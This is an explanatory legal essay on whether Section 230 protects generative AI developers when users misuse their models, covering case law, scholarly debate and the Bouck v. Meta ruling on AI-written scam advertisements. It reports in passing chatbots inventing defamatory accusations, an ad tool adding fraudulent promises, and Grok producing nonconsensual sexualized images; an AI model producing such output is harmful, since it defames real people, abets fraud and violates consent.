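# Does Section 230 shield generative AI developers from liability when their models are misused?

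## How Section 230 works and when its protection is lost

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US federal law, protects online services from most liability for content that other people provide. Congress wrote it with message boards in mind. Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and courts and legislators now have to decide whether Section 230 also protects their developers when a user uses a model to harm someone.

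Suppose a man with a grudge asks a chatbot for a news report on his former business partner's fraud conviction, though she was never convicted. The chatbot supplies a court, a date and a prison term, the man emails the report to her clients, and the clients leave. He has no money, so she sues the company that built and runs the chatbot. The company's lawyers will probably argue that Section 230 protects it because the man requested the report and sent it, so the law should treat the report as his. Her lawyers will reply that he typed one line and the company's product wrote the rest.

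### Why Congress passed the law

Congress passed Section 230 after two courts had treated online services in opposite ways. The Second Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court that covers New York, recounted the history in *Force v. Facebook*. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge held that an online service was not liable for a third party's defamatory statement. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge held that Prodigy had a publisher's responsibility for what it let users post because it filtered its boards to keep out offensive material. Together, the rulings put services that moderated content at greater legal risk than services that did not. Congress added Section 230, largely to undo the Prodigy ruling, to a bill whose main purpose was to keep sexually explicit material away from children.

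In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), another appeals court reasoned that no service could screen millions of postings, and that a company facing a possible lawsuit over each one would limit what people could post. Both rationales concern messages that other people write, which is one reason lawyers disagree about extending the law to AI.

Under the key clause, subsection (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information" that comes from "another information content provider". Subsection (c)(2) protects services that take down material in good faith because they consider it objectionable.

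### The three conditions

To be protected under Section 230(c)(1), a defendant must meet all three of the conditions that courts apply. It must provide or use an interactive computer service, the plaintiff's claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the content at issue must come from another information content provider. The Second Circuit noted that appeals courts generally agree on reading the provision broadly, in favour of protection.

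Defendants rarely have trouble meeting the service condition. Under 47 U.S.C. § 230, a business qualifies if it lets many people connect to a server, and the definition expressly covers an "access software provider" that does this. PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* describes an access software provider as a supplier of software or tools that filter, select, display or transmit content. Facebook, Snapchat and TikTok all qualified without dispute. A chatbot that people reach through a website or an app probably would too. A developer that only releases a model's weights for people to run on their own machines would have a harder time showing that it gives anyone access to a server.

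The publisher condition depends on the duty the defendant allegedly breached. Defamation is the clearest example of a claim against a publisher, but courts have also applied Section 230 to claims of housing discrimination, negligence and securities fraud. The condition is met if the defendant could be liable only because it reviewed, edited, published or failed to withdraw somebody else's content. If the alleged duty comes from another role, such as that of a manufacturer, the claim can go ahead.

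In the leading example, the parents of two young men killed in a car crash sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, for negligent design. The two died with a third young man in Wisconsin in May 2017, when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of the three had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which prints the user's real speed over a photo or video. The parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward a picture taken at 100 miles an hour or more, and that Snap knew or should have known this from news articles, a petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

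The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and much of the West, reversed. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Judge Wardlaw (2021) reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from a publisher's duties, and that Snap could have met it without altering users' posts. This was true even though Snap's whole business is publishing what users send. The parents also won on Section 230's requirement that the content come from someone else, because Snap itself had made the filter and the reward system.

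Wardlaw limited the ruling in a footnote, writing that the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing the boys other users' pictures of dangerous driving. Their complaint had conceded that the post hurt nobody and that the danger was the speeding. The business partner in the hypothetical case cannot concede this, because the false report is what hurt her. She could argue instead that the developer had a duty to give the chatbot reasonable safeguards, but a judge would then ask whether the developer could have met that duty without policing what the text said. If the text counts as the user's, *Lemmon* may not help her much. It better fits a plaintiff whose injury comes from how a product works, regardless of what any particular message contains.

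### Who provided the content

Most of the argument over AI concerns the remaining condition, that the content come from someone else. Congress defined an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information that reaches people online. Because of the words "in whole or in part", one piece of content can have several providers. A service that is partly responsible for creating or developing content is therefore also a provider of it and loses the protection for that content, even if a user wrote it or asked for it.

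Read literally, the phrase "in part" might cover any website that lays out a post or offers a form to fill in. The Ninth Circuit read the phrase more narrowly in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), which involved a site that matched people seeking housing. The court asked whether the site had "materially contributed" to the allegedly illegal content or had only offered neutral tools for communicating, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *9th Circuit Affirms Immunity for Pure Third-Party* (2008).

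The court held that Section 230 protected one feature of the site but not another. Users had to choose among set answers to questions about the sex, sexual orientation and family status they preferred in a roommate, and the plaintiffs said those questions broke the fair housing laws. The site lost its protection for this feature because, by writing the questions and requiring answers, it had helped to produce what made the content unlawful. It kept its protection for whatever users wrote in an open comment field, even if they stated a discriminatory preference, because it had not asked for one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that defends a broad Section 230, describes the site in its summary of the case as akin to a "co-developer" of the answers it required.

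Roommates.com still won the lawsuit after losing Section 230's protection, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the housing laws do not apply to a person's choice of roommate.

Plaintiffs have found material contribution hard to prove. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which usually sides with plaintiffs in these cases, observes that few companies design a service to draw out illegal content as that site did. Most offer tools that work the same way for lawful and unlawful posts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed, for now, a proposed class action over scam investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped to create the advertisements.

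Wardlaw, however, rejected the idea that companies have absolute protection for "neutral tools." Plaintiffs can still bring claims over such tools if they do not blame the company for what third parties made with them. A developer who calls a model a neutral tool must therefore still show that the output is the user's content, but in the invented case the user never mentioned a court, a date or a prison term.

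### Ranking and recommending other people's posts

Social media companies choose which posts each user sees, and plaintiffs have argued for years that this choice is the company's own contribution. Until 2024, the appeals courts mostly rejected that argument.

In *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs sued over attacks by Hamas, arguing that Facebook had given the group a forum and that its algorithms had engaged in "matchmaking" by carrying the group's message to interested users. The Second Circuit answered that publishers have always matched content with audiences, as when an editor recommends an item by putting it on a homepage or a site targets material by language or location. The judges saw no reason why a publisher should lose its protection for using an algorithm that may do this far better.

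The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result the same year. A man died from fentanyl in heroin he had bought from another user of the website Experience Project (Justia, *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group*, 2019). His mother sued, pointing to the site's recommendations and notifications. Judge Dorothy Nelson, writing for the court, found the operator immune. *Ninth Circuit Releases Another Important CDA Section 230 Opinion With Broad Application* (2019), by the law firm Proskauer, notes that the mother had not alleged that the operator required users to post anything specific. This distinguishes the case from that of the roommate site.

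*Anderson v. TikTok* departed from this line of cases. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had placed on her For You Page, a personalized feed. Weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in its own expression, protected by the First Amendment, when it compiles other people's posts according to its own editorial judgments. Writing for the Third Circuit, Judge Shwartz (2024) applied that reasoning to Section 230. She concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech rather than information supplied by another provider, so the mother's claims over it could proceed.

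The weak point in the Third Circuit's reasoning is the step from the First Amendment to Section 230. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, but the readers still wrote the letters. The *Force* judges also understood a publisher's role as selecting and arranging content, and Section 230 protects publishers of other people's content. If every act of selection becomes the service's own content, any service that curates loses most of that protection. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024) made this objection in the title of *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, thought the court was right to let the design claims proceed but disagreed with its reasoning.

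Shwartz acknowledged that the holding might depart from *Force*, *Dyroff* and several other decisions, and she kept it narrow. TikTok had promoted the video to Nylah without any specific request from her. If she had searched for it, the company might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos, a situation the court left open in a footnote. An AI developer could cite that footnote because a chatbot's output does follow a request, but the footnote is about videos that other users had already made and uploaded. Judge Matey, who dissented in part, would have protected TikTok for hosting the videos, though not for knowingly distributing and recommending them. An appeals court's reading binds only the federal courts in its own region, so for now the answer depends partly on where a plaintiff sues.

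### What the law never blocks

Section 230 has exceptions that apply no matter who wrote the content. Judge Nguyen of the Ninth Circuit listed them in an August 2026 opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The law does not affect federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors can still charge a company. It also does not affect intellectual property law or communications privacy law. Since 2018, it has also allowed federal civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking.

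A state may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but nobody may bring a claim or impose liability under a state or local law that conflicts with it. This matters for misuse of AI because the claims an injured person would usually bring (defamation, negligence, product liability) arise under state law. Section 230 has no general exception for state criminal law either. The plaintiffs in *Force* tried to avoid Section 230 by arguing that a civil suit based on a federal criminal statute should count as criminal enforcement, but the Second Circuit rejected the argument.

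### A defence to liability

Nguyen's opinion, issued on 10 August 2026, settled what kind of protection Section 230 gives in the Ninth Circuit. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that encourage addictive behaviour and fail to protect young users. The trial judge found that Section 230 barred some claims, but she allowed others to continue. Meta appealed immediately.

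Federal litigants normally get one appeal, after final judgment. A narrow exception covers orders that conclusively settle an important question separate from the merits and that a later appeal could not correct. The EFF gives the standard example of a government official claiming qualified immunity. The official can appeal immediately because the immunity is partly a right not to stand trial, which would be lost if the trial went ahead. Meta argued that Section 230 confers the same sort of right, citing the words "no cause of action may be brought" in the provision on state law and earlier opinions that used the phrase "immunity from suit".

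The panel disagreed. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Congress may have mentioned causes of action to cover suits for court orders as well as for damages. When Congress wants to spare someone a trial, it says so explicitly, as it did in a public-health statute that makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". The judges conceded that their court had used the word "immunity" loosely, but it had never decided this point. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have squarely decided it, reached the same conclusion in 2016. Section 230 is therefore a defence to liability, and a defendant who loses on it at the start can appeal when the case is over.

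Sophia Cope (2026) of the EFF argued in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to Fight* that the ruling makes early dismissal harder for services of every size. This is true in one respect, which is that a defendant whose Section 230 defense is rejected can no longer appeal before trial. Defendants can still file a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case early on the assumption that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the test for granting it has not changed. EPIC (2026) welcomed the loss of early appeals in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*. The ruling affected Meta immediately. The California Attorney General (2026) announced in *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* that the panel had also refused to stop a trial due to start that week.

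A defendant can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early. Meta had done so over an earlier ruling in the same litigation, and the judge refused. For an AI developer sued in California, the first judge's view of Section 230 may therefore decide whether the company faces evidence-gathering and perhaps a trial, along with the resulting pressure to settle. Where the law is unsettled, that judge may prefer to wait before ruling out a claim. The judge in Meta's case was sceptical of the plaintiffs' theory that the company had failed to warn users, but let it continue "for now" because the law was in flux.

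## Whether a model's output is third-party content

A developer whose model produced something harmful can rely on Section 230 only if somebody else provided the text. Lawyers who favour protection have proposed that the provider is the user who typed the prompt or the people who wrote the model's training data. Most commentators reject both proposals when the model produces something new, but they are more willing to accept protection when it repeats or tidies up what a person has already written.

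### Justice Gorsuch's question

Justice Neil Gorsuch made the best-known judicial comment on the issue during the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* on 21 February 2023. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the 2015 ISIS attacks in Paris, had sued Google over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, Gorsuch began with the definition of an access software provider, which covers tools for "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". He asked the family's lawyer, Schnapper, to assume that search engines do these things and normally keep their protection, and that a company becomes a content provider only by going further. Gorsuch then restated what he took to be Schnapper's argument, that the "neutral tools" rule is wrong because AI can generate content even when it follows neutral rules.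 "Artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," he said. Such content would go beyond picking and digesting, "and that is not protected". Gorsuch treated this as an assumption, saying "let's assume that's right".

He asked what would follow for YouTube. The Court could treat an "up next" suggestion as YouTube's own content or as mere picking and choosing. It could also send the case back for the Ninth Circuit to consider whether a neutral algorithm can create content. Schnapper replied that this was not his theory but he would accept it.

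Gorsuch's remark about AI was therefore an assumption within a question about recommendations, and the Court never adopted it. In its unsigned opinion in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (May 2023), the Court saw little if any plausible claim in the family's complaint, so it declined "to address the application of Section 230" (quoted by Middle Tennessee State University, MTSU) and returned the case to the lower court. Lower courts do not have to follow Gorsuch's remark, but it shows how a judge might use the statute's wording to distinguish digesting existing content from generating new content. Developers can use the same wording, since a chatbot that summarizes a web page arguably digests it.

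### Perault's case against protection

The day after the hearing, Matt Perault's *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023) set out the full argument against protection. Perault directed a technology policy centre at the University of North Carolina at the time, and he now heads AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that Gorsuch had said AI would probably fall outside the law, which is firmer than the transcript supports, but Perault's own argument does not depend on the remark.

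Perault started from the words "in part" in Section 230's definition of an information content provider. A large language model like the one behind ChatGPT drafts text on a topic or summarizes search results, and Perault found it hard to imagine a court deciding that the model did not develop that content at least in part. Twitter, by contrast, does not draft its users' tweets, and most Google results only identify existing websites. He allowed for exceptions, such as a model that only ranks search results or chooses which existing passage to highlight.

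He had mixed feelings about this outcome. He thought liability would give engineers a reason to stop models from producing bomb-making instructions, for example. But if any user could draw a company into a long lawsuit by prompting its model to write something unlawful, the company would limit what the model does, restrict it to vetted users or withdraw it from some states. These restrictions would block lawful speech as well as unlawful speech. Google and Microsoft could afford the legal bills, but the expense might keep start-ups out of the market.

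Perault considered two amendments to Section 230. Congress could delete the words "in part" or declare that a language model is not a content provider when it answers a query. He thought the first would widen protection for every online service and the second would leave developers with too little reason to prevent illegal output. He preferred a separate law giving developers a narrow immunity that would expire after two years, with exceptions for cases such as active involvement in federal crimes. Researchers and government-funded audit committees would study the models' effects during that time. He doubted that Congress would pass any of these proposals.

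The drawbacks Perault described are reasons to change the law, but a court cannot use them to treat the user as the sole author of a text. His first proposed amendment also helps show why current law is hard on developers, because Congress would have to remove "in part" from Section 230 to give them the protection they want.

### What the law's authors think

Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, wrote Section 230 and agree that it does not cover chatbots' own output. Cox told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that a protected service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content", a remark reprinted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023), an interviewer later asked him about ChatGPT's false statement that a named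 law professor had sexually harassed a student. Cox answered that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that".

That September, Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, said that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". Wyden repeated this view in January 2026, after users of the social network X had prompted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualized images of women without their consent and, reportedly, of children. "AI chatbots are not protected by Section 230 for content they generate," he told Gizmodo for *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*. He called on the states to act if the federal Justice Department would not.

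Courts have little reason to defer to these statements, because nothing said after the vote can have influenced it. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, a case about vaccine injuries, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) wrote that legislative history made after a law's enactment "is not a legitimate tool of statutory interpretation". The Court was rejecting a report by a committee of a later Congress, and press interviews given 27 or more years after the vote deserve even less deference. A judge may still find Cox and Wyden's reading of "in part" convincing, but their authorship should not count in its favor.

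### Miers's case for protection

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, responded to Perault in a March 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She argued that ChatGPT does not materially contribute to what makes an answer unlawful.

She gave two reasons. The first was that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user types a prompt, so it works like the protected comment box on Roommates.com. The second was that its answers consist entirely of information other people put on the web, which makes it comparable to a search engine.

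Courts have protected search engines even when they display text of their own. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that a Google result for his name wrongly suggested he was involved in a case of indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 covered the snippet, the short extract Google shows under a link. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a trial court protected autocomplete, the feature that suggests search terms. The court reasoned that the suggestions showed only that other websites and users had connected the plaintiff's name with those terms.

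Miers added that independent developers could not survive the lawsuits, and that plaintiffs could bait a chatbot into unlawful answers to sue. She accepted that a company would probably lose its protection if it hard-coded unlawful responses.

### Replies to Miers

The comparison with search snippets is the weakest part of the argument, because the words in the *O'Kroley* snippet came from someone else's page. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that Google only made changes such as removing spaces and altering the font.

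A chatbot's words often have no third-party source. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a language model predicts what should come next from the prompt and the words it has already produced, and generally does not copy any particular work. An early version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the paper, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, and he and his co-authors suspect that the model associated his name with the subject. If nobody had ever made the accusation, the developer has no other author to point to. *Sorry Sydney*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that a model transforms its training material so thoroughly that the output is new information.

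Autocomplete is technically closer to generative AI, because it also predicts words. According to the Congressional Research Service, the autocomplete rulings could extend to a product that completes sentences. But the courts in those cases reasoned that a suggested term reflects connections other people have already made. A model's paragraph reporting a conviction, with a court and a date, may assert something that no person has ever asserted.

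Miers conceded in a comment under her Techdirt article that the argument from training text was not her strongest. She put more weight on the prompt. But the comment box on Roommates.com displayed the words the user had typed, whereas a chatbot takes in one set of words and returns another. A model writes nothing without a prompt, so the user is one cause of the output. But the user is not solely responsible for it, just as a client who commissions a memoir is not solely responsible for what the ghostwriter puts in.

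A developer could still argue that the model is a neutral tool because the same process generates lawful and unlawful answers. Gorsuch questioned this rule. A process can treat every request alike and still create content. If a court finds that the developer created the output, it may not need to decide whether the tool was neutral.

Miers has since changed her mind. In January 2026 she told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" and that their developers are at least partial creators of the output, which puts them outside Section 230. She now favours a new immunity designed for generative AI, but still objects to excluding AI from Section 230 altogether. At a panel described by Hiroki, she warned that a blanket exclusion could affect the ranking, sorting and editing of other people's content.

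Other writers still defend a version of her original view. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarizes an article by the lawyer Louis Shaheen, who concludes that the statute protects AI output because it stems from users' prompts, although he thinks this protection is too broad and harmful. Veronica Arias of the University of Pennsylvania argues that the company cannot be the speaker because all the content comes from third parties. Both treat whoever supplied the raw material as the source of the finished text, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that also covers anyone who developed the text in part.

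Section 230 defines a content provider as a "person or entity". Henderson and colleagues note that AI systems are neither, which weakens another possible argument for immunity, that the chatbot itself is the "other" content provider. The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason, has warned that immunity for libellous AI output would leave the victim without recourse "against anyone".

### How the answer varies with the system

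Henderson and colleagues reject a blanket rule for or against immunity. They place AI systems on a spectrum from search engines, which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to "creative engines", which are less likely to be covered. A basic language model usually operates near the creative end, but it moves towards the search end when it reproduces passages from its training data or reuses text from the user's prompt.

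A system that can only quote existing pages has the best claim to protection, though even exact quotation can mislead. The paper describes one such system that, when asked what to do during a seizure, quoted a medical website's list of what not to do. The words all came from the website, but the system gave them a harmful meaning by presenting them as instructions.

Many chatbots now search the web and write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer resembles a search snippet when it stays close to its sources. But the answer may also contain a claim that appears in none of them, and a citation beside that claim can make it look more reliable.

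A model's output also looks more like the developer's own speech when the developer hires contractors to write and refine the model's answers. Ratings that users give without the developer's direction are weaker evidence of this. A business that only hosts another company's model probably keeps its Section 230 protection, but the company that built the model may not.

If Section 230 protection depends on how closely a model's output copies third-party content, a company that repeats third parties' encouragement of suicide word for word might keep its protection, while a company that trains its model to avoid such passages might lose it. That could discourage safety training. Congress passed Section 230 partly to end a similar penalty on Prodigy for moderating its boards. Copyright law creates the opposite incentive, because the more closely a system copies its sources, the harder it is to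 defend the copying as fair use.

As a remedy, they suggest reading subsection (c)(2), which protects the good-faith removal of objectionable material, so that efforts to remove false speech never increase a developer's liability. But they doubt that the subsection would cover a model whose messages the company itself had crafted.

Their approach fits the statute better than a blanket rule does, because the definition of a content provider applies to a particular piece of information. The same company can host one answer and co-author the next. But a judge may need evidence about how the system produced an answer, and Section 230 helps defendants most when it ends a case before anyone gathers evidence.

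### Four outputs from one chatbot

Suppose the man with a grudge against his former business partner uses the same chatbot four times. Each time, he publishes the output, and someone it harms sues the developer.

If a user asks a chatbot what has been written online about a woman, and it quotes a blog post that falsely accuses her of fraud, Section 230 probably protects the developer because the blogger created the accusation. Protection is less clear if the chatbot leaves out the next sentence, in which the blogger withdraws the accusation, or introduces the quotation with a false statement of its own.

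Next he types his own false accusation and asks the chatbot to correct the grammar. He wrote the defamatory part, and the corrections don't add to it. This is close to the formatting changes in *O'Kroley*, so the developer is probably protected again. That protection is less certain if he asks for a more convincing version and the chatbot changes "she faced questions about fraud" to "she has a conviction for fraud", because the chatbot has then added the most damaging claim. The law firm Crowell warns in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that Section 230 may not protect the use of generative AI to enhance or revise users' content.

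He then turns to fraud himself and asks the chatbot in one line for an advertisement for a fund that doubles investors' money in a month. The fund does not exist. The chatbot returns a full page with invented customer testimonials and an invented regulator's approval. The man supplied the central lie, but the chatbot added other false statements that may have persuaded the victims. A court could reasonably find that the developer contributed to what made the advertisement unlawful.

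The case is harder if a fraudster asks only for an advertisement for a new fund and receives ordinary sales copy. An honest fund manager could use the same text, and only the fraudster's plan to keep the money makes it fraudulent. The developer would argue that it contributed nothing unlawful, and the victims would reply that its product wrote every word. Courts developed the material contribution test mainly for services that handle other people's content, and it is uncertain how far the test helps a company whose product composed the text. Generative AI has since come before a court in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about scam advertisements.

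Finally, he asks an innocent question about her career, and the chatbot states that she has a fraud conviction. Neither he nor any website had made the accusation. The developer's claim to protection is weakest here because the chatbot created the unlawful part. His request for a news report about a conviction he had made up is less clear-cut, because he supplied the accusation and the chatbot added the court, date and prison term that made it believable. The developer could argue that he was responsible for the defamation, but it would still have to explain why it was not partly responsible for those details.

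A developer without Section 230 immunity could still win a lawsuit. Defamation law often requires proof of what the defendant knew, and Henderson and colleagues expect that requirement to defeat many claims over AI output, particularly those by public figures.

### When the user and the developer are both providers

A user who deliberately prompts a model for something unlawful is an information content provider. But one piece of content can have several providers, so the user's role does not protect a developer that also helped create the unlawful part. A court can hold the user liable and still let the claim against the developer proceed, without deciding which of them is more to blame.

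In January 2026, Musk wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences "as if they upload illegal content". That may be a fair way to treat users, but it does not settle whether Section 230 protects the company, because Grok makes the image from a user's description rather than receiving an existing image. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status for which he sees no clear precedent.

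Developers have a better argument when a user has worked hard to defeat their safeguards. Miers told *Reason* that it is difficult to justify liability if a company took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got around them. Her point is mainly about whether the developer was at fault. In a negligence case, a court could reject the claim because the developer had taken reasonable care, even if it decided that the output was partly the developer's own.

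## What courts and AI companies have done in actual cases

Few judges have applied Section 230 to generative AI. The most detailed ruling rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 shielded it in a case about its software for writing advertisements. Companies that run chatbots have mostly relied on other defences.

### Bouck v. Meta

*Bouck* began with a stock fraud. Scammers ran advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which well-known financial figures seemed to endorse free investment groups. One ad used Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, to promise daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy shares in a small Chinese company, China Liberal Education Holdings. The share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025. The scammers' partners were using the demand to sell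 240 million shares they had secretly acquired, and when the market found out, the price fell to 15 cents. The victims sued Meta, which owns all three services, and claimed losses of more than $300 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these events in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the order that later ended the case.

Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence on 24 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. The plaintiffs pointed to three tools that Meta offers advertisers. Flexible Format chooses the images and layout each viewer sees, Dynamic Creative recombines pictures and text into new versions, and Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write text and to create or alter images. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used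 these tools to run ads, including at least 86 versions of the Subramanian advertisement.

The fraud consisted of false statements in the advertisements, so Seeborg had to decide whether Meta might have written any of them. He relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement asking users if they were interested in making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced that line and others the journalist had not written, including an invitation to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything offensive. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without "inspiration from the scammers", but concluded that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

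That reasoning conflicts with Miers's 2023 argument that the prompt makes the user responsible for the output. The evidence was weaker, however. The Reuters test showed what the tool could do, and the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used it, but a trial would have had to establish which false statements the tool wrote and which the scammers wrote themselves.

Seeborg let the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud go ahead. Aiding and abetting requires knowledge of the fraud, and Meta said it had relied heavily on automated systems to review the advertisements. Seeborg thought the advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer Meta's knowledge from that review alone. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked the tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits. If other judges accept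 this, a developer could be treated as knowing of a fraud as soon as a user types the prompt, even if no employee reads it.

The law professor Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objected that Seeborg had treated general knowledge of fraud as knowledge of this particular fraud. She also thought he had penalized Meta for reviewing advertisements automatically rather than not at all, a penalty like the one in the Prodigy case. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, complained that Seeborg's discussion of when a machine "knows" something was too superficial.

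Meta then used the plaintiffs' success to argue that the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA) barred their lawsuit. SLUSA bars large class actions that use state law to complain of false statements made in connection with buying or selling certain securities, including the shares in this case. Meta argued that the lawsuit fit this description if its tool had written the statements that led people to buy. The plaintiffs answered that the advertisements never mentioned the company's shares and only drew people into chat groups. Seeborg ruled on 11 June that SLUSA applied if the statements had influenced the purchases, and that the claims failed anyway if they had not. He dismissed the case but left the plaintiffs free to refile under federal securities law. Goldman suspects they won't, because such claims are much harder to plead.

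In July, another judge in the district dismissed two similar suits against Meta on the same ground. Investors in two related cases, apparently those two, have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026). None of this undoes the March ruling on Section 230, which Seeborg restated in June. SLUSA also wouldn't help a developer sued by a single fraud victim or by someone a chatbot had defamed.

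### Suddeth v. Meta

On the same day in March, Seeborg accepted Meta's Section 230 defence in *Suddeth v. Meta*, the class action over scam advertisements. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used. Advertisements featuring John Suddeth, an adviser in Florida, promoted a Chinese healthcare stock that lost about 90 percent of its value within minutes.

In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers alone had created the advertisements but that Meta's algorithms had spread them. They argued that amplifying a message is a way of developing it. Judge Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". Following *Dyroff*, he held that the targeting tools were neutral and that the scammers had chosen to use them for fraud. He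 gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint.

Both cases involved Meta and much the same fraud, and the outcome depended on what the plaintiffs alleged the company's software had done. Lawyers for future victims will presumably allege that AI wrote part of the advertisement if they have a basis for the claim.

The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* also argued that their state-law claims over the use of their names and likenesses fell under Section 230's exception for intellectual property, an argument that other people imitated by AI might have tried. Seeborg rejected it, following Ninth Circuit decisions that limit the exception to established federal rights, such as patents, copyrights and trademarks.

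### How much weight Bouck can bear

Seeborg had a precedent in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which a billionaire sued over cryptocurrency advertisements that impersonated him. Judge P. Casey Pitts of the same court found a factual dispute over whether Meta's advertising systems were neutral tools or had themselves contributed to the content, as CEB (2024), a California legal publisher, summarized it. Forrest alleged that Meta ultimately determined how the finished advertisements looked. The *Bouck* plaintiffs went further, alleging that Meta's AI had written some of the lies. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call the *Bouck* ruling unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit because it treated AI-generated advertising as potentially the platform's own creation.

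The *Bouck* decision has limited legal force. Seeborg was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he did not find that Meta's tool wrote any part of the fraudulent advertisements. Section 230 is also an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to prove that it applies. A plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that leave the defence in dispute, and *Bouck* shows only that these plaintiffs had done so. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the decision binds no other court and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

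Losing at this stage is costly for a defendant, though, because it cannot appeal immediately, as *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) confirmed. The reasoning may also persuade judges in chatbot cases. A developer whose product writes a whole text from a one-line prompt would have to explain why it deserves more protection than the maker of a tool that embellishes someone else's advertisement.

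### How chatbot developers have defended themselves

OpenAI has invoked Section 230 at least once, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, where the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blamed ChatGPT for his death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences and also attributed the harm to the boy's "misuse" of the product. An answer usually lists every defence a company might want later, so the listing is only weak evidence of how much OpenAI expects from the argument.

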